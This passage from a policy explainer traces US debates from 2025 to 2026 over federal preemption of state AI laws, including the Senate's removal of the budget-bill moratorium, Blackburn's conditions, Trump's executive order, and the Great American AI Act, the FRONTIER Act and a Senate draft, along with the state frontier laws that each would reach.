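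Tillis did not speak in the exchange, and his reason for voting no is unclear. His opposition to the wider budget bill does not explain the vote, because Paul also planned to vote against the bill and still voted to remove the pause. Tillis had just announced his retirement, so he had less to fear from angry callers than most of his colleagues.

The strike amendment removed all of section 40012, including the $500 million in new money that states could have received and the condition attached to it. The dispute over whether the pause threatened states' existing BEAD grants no longer mattered. Later on Tuesday, Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass the bill in the Senate, Communications Daily reported. Trump signed the bill on 4 July with no limit on state AI laws in it.

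## A pause without federal rules, and preemption in exchange for them

In June 2025, people used "preemption" to mean either replacing state laws with a federal standard or stopping their enforcement without replacing them. The pause in the budget bill would have done only the second, because it contained no rules for AI companies to follow instead.

The two ideas were already mixed together at a hearing that Cruz chaired in May 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Cruz asked whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some form of federal preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but he liked the idea of a single, light-touch federal approach. His answer supported a federal standard, but later that month the House voted for a ten-year moratorium without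 one.

### Whether a pause would have helped

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, made the usual case against state AI laws at a Senate hearing in September 2025. He said the laws made it "extraordinarily difficult" for companies to offer their products across the country and gave "more power" to large firms, which can afford to comply. Roll Call (2025) reported that Cruz had raised preemption but did not explain what a federal standard would contain.

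State laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models do not differ much. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the worry about a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Illinois legislators reused parts of the California and New York laws and added an independent audit, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A company that met the Illinois requirements would probably have little left to do to comply in the other two states.

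The patchwork is more real outside frontier safety. States have been writing separate rules on how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI, and legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Kratsios's point about small firms also fits some laws well. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which the Massachusetts Democrat published with her draft AI bill, objects that startups and open-source developers have to comply along with the largest companies.

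Supporters of a pause also invoke China. Trump has said that letting states clutter the rules for AI is too risky in a race with China. But a costly rule slows a company down whichever government wrote it, so this is mainly an argument for light rules. It is an argument against state law in particular only to the extent that differences between states' rules slow companies down. If the frontier laws mostly require what companies already do, as CSIS found, their effect on the race is probably small. Rules on children's chatbots have even less to do with which country trains the strongest model.

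R Street argued that a pause would give Congress time to work out a policy. Opponents replied that it would remove much of the pressure on Congress to do so. The companies that most want a federal law want it because it would override state laws. A pause would already give them that, so they would have little reason to accept federal duties in return.

Later events give this objection some support. Trahan's draft would turn frontier laws from California, New York and Illinois into national rules, and if a pause had discouraged those laws, she would have had less to copy. But there were other sources of pressure besides state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a remarkable shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

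The pressure has not produced a comprehensive federal law either. In its June tracker of selected federal AI bills, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent. Trump signed it in May 2025, before the Senate took up the pause. A pause with an end date would create some pressure of its own as the date approached. Trahan's office defends the three-year limit in her draft on that ground, but five years is a long time to wait for that effect in AI.

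### Blackburn's condition

When the Senate removed the pause, Blackburn restated her condition more precisely. Her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that Congress could not block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework".

The word "preemptive" confirms that she was willing to override state law, provided the federal rules came first. The word "like" allows for other laws, but both of her examples protect ordinary internet users, and neither is aimed at a model that could help someone build a weapon. Congress could therefore meet her condition without passing a federal counterpart to the states' frontier AI laws.

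Her later proposals are consistent with this reading. In December 2025 she announced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create "one federal rulebook for AI", according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It included the Kids Online Safety Act and her NO FAKES Act, which would protect artists from unauthorized digital copies. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, she contrasted federal standards with "pushing AI amnesty", the phrase Bannon and Davis had used against her deal with Cruz. She wrote in The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* that the bill would "preempt state protections with strong federal guardrails", including a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to minors.

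By June 2026 Blackburn was leading negotiations with the White House on a package that would override state AI laws, her spokesperson told Axios (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). The spokesperson said it would include the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. Passing everything in one package would avoid limiting the states before federal protections existed. The spokesperson did not mention a privacy framework, so Blackburn may have been ready to accept less than she had asked for in 2025.

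It is harder to tell how much Blackburn would let states regulate AI. The Daily Signal reported that she thought they should be able to add protections for children. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, agreed and said she would prefer a federal "floor rather than a ceiling". If states can add to the federal rules, companies will still face different rules in different states on protecting children, the subject Blackburn cares about most.

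### Later attempts to override state law

Supporters of a moratorium next looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The Office of Representative Matsui (2025) published a letter to congressional leaders on 26 November opposing any attempt to use the bill to "reintroduce a sweeping moratorium". Congress passed the bill without a moratorium.

On 11 December 2025, Trump acted on his own by signing an executive order. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to restrict broadband grants to states with AI laws, much as the Senate pause would have done. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

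An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and on money Congress had already provided. As of mid-June 2026, the Associated Press had found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld funds under the order. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law in October.

The administration still wanted a statute. In its March 2026 policy framework, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to keep laws of "general applicability", including those that protect children and consumers, according to Tech Policy Press. Lawyers had argued over similar terms in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. But the administration also asked Congress for laws on children, intellectual property and free speech, which the 2025 pause did not include.

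The main proposals differ most in what they would put in place of state law:

| Proposal | Length | State laws spared | Federal rules offered | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Five years | Generally applicable laws, subject to the burden test | None | Condition on broadband money |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | No end date | Laws on fraud, consumers and children, by White House assurance | None | Lawsuits and threats to withhold grants |
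| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three years | Laws on using or deploying AI; general laws; common law | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No end date | Most laws outside frontier safety | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Statute |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Statute |

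Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the discussion draft of **the Great American AI Act** on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for avoiding catastrophes, report safety incidents and hire outside auditors, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties.

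The draft does offer federal rules in exchange for preemption, but the exchange is uneven. It would replace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws with federal rules. It would also override AB 2013, although the federal transparency duties would cover only frontier developers. It would preempt part of a California law that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, and ask a federal agency to write voluntary standards instead. Many companies would have fewer obligations than before on these last two subjects.

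A month before the draft appeared, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) had warned that preemption could threaten Massachusetts' law against deepfake revenge porn and state codes for children's online safety. The published text largely removes this concern for the deepfake law, since a ban on spreading such images regulates the use of AI. It is less clear whether the draft would spare codes that govern how companies design their products for children. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thought the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that on 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but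 thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

**The FRONTIER Act**, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable laws, laws on the use of AI and laws protecting minors. The word "new" suggests that existing state duties might survive, but the summary says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

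Some critics supported the narrower text. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Carson still objected, pointing out in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the preemption no longer had an end date. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) still says the preemption lasts three years, a figure that seems to come from the June draft.

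Carson's more important objection was that the preemption would begin at once, while the market of private auditors that the bill depends on would take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had warned in June that enacting preemption before the substantive federal rules exist could leave a gap. A law meant to replace state rules could therefore work partly as a pause for its first few years. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

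The Senate draft came from Cruz, Majority Leader Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state laws. This was a considerable change for Cruz, who had pushed a pause with no federal rules in 2025. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

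Cantwell was not part of those talks, but she and Blackburn, though from different parties, both object to preemption without adequate federal rules. Cantwell told the Senate in September that she wanted "strong federal standards" and independent testing, and she has since proposed her own frontier AI framework. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to Cantwell's framework, that a federal framework would benefit consumers and industry only if it overrode state law.

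The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, would normally become its chair. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and a standard strict enough for Cantwell may be too strict for Trump. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

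### State laws that a five-year pause would have reached

The clearest example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to plan against catastrophes. The Illinois bill, SB 315, was awaiting a decision from Governor JB Pritzker in mid-June 2026.

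Like Colorado's AI Act, all three measures regulate AI by name, so the compromise would not have exempted them. A state that took the new broadband money could not have enforced them until about 2030. California might have tried to keep enforcing its whistleblower protections by arguing that they regulate employers and not AI models, but that argument would not have covered the safety plans and incident reports.

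New state laws on children's chatbots would have had a better chance, since the compromise listed children's online safety among its exemptions. But if the burden test applied to every exemption, a law written only for chatbots would have faced the same dispute as the ELVIS Act.

But each state could have declined the money. California's allocation from the original broadband fund was about $1.86 billion, and the same share of the new $500 million would have been roughly $20 million. Newsom seems very unlikely to have given up SB 53 for that. If Cruz was right about the funding terms, the pause would probably not have blocked the frontier AI laws that AI companies most wanted Congress to override. It would have had more effect in states that needed the money and had no major AI law to lose, where legislators would have had less reason to write one.
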